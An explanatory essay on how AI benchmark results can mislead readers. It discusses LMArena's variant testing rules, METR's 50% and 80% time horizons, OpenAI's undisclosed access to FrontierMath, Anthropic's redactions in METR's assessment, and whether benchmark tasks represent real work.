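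The operators' strongest claim was that they published a score only for the model a developer released. The programmer Willison was disappointed with this answer because it did not address the main problem, which was that a developer could still submit dozens of models and release the one that scored highest. Willison was right, because a rule about which scores appear on the leaderboard does not stop a developer from using all its models' scores to choose which one to release.

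In May 2025, LMArena changed its rules (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had already found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

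Arena later tightened its rules for preliminary scores. Under its April 30 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until the model collects enough fresh votes, however many variants the developer tried. A developer that wants a score before a model's official launch must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

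Fresh votes remove the bias only if Arena stops counting the old ones. After ten equally good variants have received 3,000 votes each, the highest rating is about 10 points too high. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to that variant's total reduces the error to 6 points, while using only the fresh votes reduces it to zero. Arena has not stated in its rules which method it uses.

Arena also has not adopted two of the researchers' main recommendations: to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a model before the test ends. In its 2025 rules, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in the newer ones it promises only portions of the data.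 Anyone who plots Arena ratings over time should therefore leave out preliminary scores, or at least mark them.

### Which success rate the headline uses

A publisher can leave out a measure as easily as a model. METR calculated both a 50% and an 80% time horizon for three models released within a few months:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
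| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |

A writer who wants to show rapid progress can truthfully say that the horizon tripled in under three months, while one who wants to show slow progress can say that it rose by 70%, to little more than an hour. METR publishes both horizons, so most of the selection happens when other people copy only one. A reader who finds a single horizon in an article should look up the other and check whether the article's conclusion still holds.

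The fitted line can also influence what readers see in the points. dprkay redrew METR's graph of progress inside Anthropic without trend lines, concerned that the original strongly framed data that readers could interpret on their own, but did not suggest that METR had acted badly. A reader can do the same by covering the line with a hand. If the bend is no longer visible, the reader has reason to look for a formal test of it.

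gw, who had criticized METR for leaving the catch-up explanation out of its post on OpenAI's pretraining loss, also called the main plot "clickbaity" because many people would see the sudden change without reading further. METR had left out an interpretation here, not a result, which is easier for readers to discover and correct.

### Money and access: FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. It did not say at the time that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in the benchmark's paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. No earlier model had passed 2%.

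In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI explained on the forum LessWrong that a contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI therefore knew about the omission and had agreed to it, which makes it more serious than an oversight. The omission is not evidence that anyone falsified a score. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke the promise. But a company can benefit from access to a test without training on it, for example by using the test to choose between two versions of a model. Readers needed to know about OpenAI's access to judge how much weight to give the result.

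Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or different problems, since OpenAI's announcement appeared to be based on an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The public model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

The standard errors of the two scores are about 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, so the 15-point gap between the scores is about four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. The extra problems cannot explain the whole gap either, if all 180 of the old ones were still in the set. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45, and even if it had failed all the new ones, 45 out of 290 would be 15.5%. Most of the remaining difference probably came from the model, its settings or the scaffold.

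OpenAI disclosed in December that the 25% score took an unusually large amount of computing power. But a line joining that score to later scores of ordinary public models would have shown no progress, or a decline, after o3. A reader judging any record score needs to know who ran the test and whether customers can use the same model at the same settings.

Keeping the problems private stops developers from training on them, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the organization that holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organizations, including Chatbot Arena and Scale AI, that hide some or all of their evaluation process. Such an evaluator can name its funders and list who has seen the questions without revealing the questions themselves. Epoch AI later went further by withholding the solutions to 50 FrontierMath problems from OpenAI,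 so that it could compare a model's results on those problems with its results on the rest.

### What Anthropic withheld from METR's readers

METR was more open about its restrictions in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. At the top of the report, METR said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found especially informative for its conclusions. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted information. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

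METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main items missing from the public report: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can use a list like this to see which of METR's conclusions they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the evidence.

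In return, METR had far more access than outside evaluators usually get. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but considers some information commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it shows that information to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions.

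Readers can check some of those conclusions better than others:

| METR's conclusion | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Redraw the published points and fit other lines, but not retest the unreleased models |
| The speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute | Very little, because the compute data are confidential |
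| AI caused a majority of the speed-up, perhaps 80% | Very little, because Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence |

The 1.9 figure depends on choices that METR disclosed. Bot Mutiny gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. The figure is 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

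Mowshowitz points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from the public models alone. The unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend. The most informative points on the graph therefore come from models that outsiders cannot test, and readers have to trust that METR saw all the relevant internal models, including any disappointing ones.

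News reports left out some of METR's qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, began by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had written about capabilities on well-specified tasks, and had compared the recent rate with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. A company's benchmark scores can improve twice as fast without every part of its AI development speeding up that much.

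Financial ties and relationships are worth checking here, as they were in the FrontierMath case. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, which creates pressure even without payment and even after it is disclosed.

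METR has shown some willingness to criticize Anthropic anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed with that conclusion based on other evidence. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative, and objected to the survey's small sample and framing.

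The access also helped METR show that a public statement was less informative than it could have been. In August, Anthropic had publicly described a large speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor of two or more seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it made a value close to the threshold sound clearly below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

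METR's access was worth having even on these terms, because the public could not have learned this without it. Mowshowitz similarly accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. But the result cannot settle a disagreement between experts, because only one side has seen the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to withhold the most compelling evidence.

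Readers can't infer from the redactions whether the hidden evidence supports or weakens the case for a speed-up. Anthropic had a reason to understate a speed-up, which would have consequences under its safety policy, but also a reason to overstate it, because rapid progress might impress investors and the company had just sold shares to the public. METR had seen the evidence and still described its own conclusions as very uncertain.

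Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so there was no finding to suppress, but the assessment is not evidence about that division. An agreement could reduce both problems by fixing the questions at the start and setting a date, perhaps a year later, when the company must release the redacted data or explain why they are still sensitive.

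### Whether the tasks represent the work

Even a complete and independent graph can mislead readers who assume its tasks represent work that nobody tested. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay on the news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's graph has become a bellwether of AI progress even though the test is not designed well enough for that role. In a reply to readers on Transformer, Witkin accepts that the data can show that AI is improving at software engineering, but considers them too noisy to show anything more detailed.

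Witkin's objection goes too far when applied to growth over several years. On METR's original suite, the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes, which is 20 times the estimate for the first GPT-4. Noise in the choice of tasks cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. The objection is much stronger against fine comparisons, such as whether one new model is ahead of another or whether the doubling time has recently changed. Kwa made a similar point in METR's January note, writing that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

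METR had also compared time horizons across different fields and found similar trends, but Witkin replies that the other tests share many of the same weaknesses. If every test leaves out unclear instructions and slow feedback, their agreement is weak evidence about work that has both. Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure this in their March 2025 paper by rating the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. The trend may therefore extend to somewhat messier work, but the test contained nothing as messy as ordinary research.

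Naam tried to measure the gap directly by comparing forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Besides the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps for matched models, Naam reports ratios of 111 and 114 for the original *AI 2027* scenario. For the best model available on September 1, the 80% horizon inferred from Epoch AI's index was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

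The choice of model greatly affects how dramatic the comparison looks. If the same internal figures underlie both comparisons with OpenAI, switching from matched models to the best available model raises the ratio fourfold, from 33 to 133, without any new evidence about messy work. Naam discusses the related objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others. Using the same model on both sides avoids this problem, so 33 and 41 are the better figures to quote.

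Another objection is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. METR did not publish the 26.7-hour figure, which is above the 16-hour limit of the suite then in use. An error in the conversion would weaken the forecasters' extension of the graph, not METR's measurements.

Some of the companies' internal tasks may also be impossible, perhaps because the instructions omit something essential. Even a few such tasks can strongly affect a comparison at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to solve 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With a success curve of slope $\beta = 1$, its 80% horizon falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, while its 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

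The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a problem, while a company might count the time its own experts need. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. At that ratio, a task that METR would list as one hour could count as 3 to 12 minutes for the company. A 5-fold difference, combined with the example with impossible tasks, would produce a 20-fold gap even if the models performed no worse on the company's work than on METR's.

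These objections weaken Naam's claim that the charts are wrong more than they weaken the warning to readers. Someone who hears that AI can do a 27-hour task will probably picture an employee's work, and Naam's comparison shows how wrong that expectation can be. Naam attributes the problem to a selection bias in benchmarks, which favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and does not accuse anyone of bad faith. METR knows about the bias and has begun to test work that calls for judgment.

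Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, welcomed that change. Newsroom America reports that he was not surprised by the models' poor results on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. Kapoor was criticizing the limits of existing tests, and it would be unfair to cite him as accusing METR of choosing its tasks to make AI look good.

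A reader can test a headline by adding the conditions it omits. In November, one article said that AI could finish a week's worth of human work. If the figure was a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the fuller claim is that the best models have about an even chance of completing a well-specified, checkable task that would take a skilled newcomer a week.
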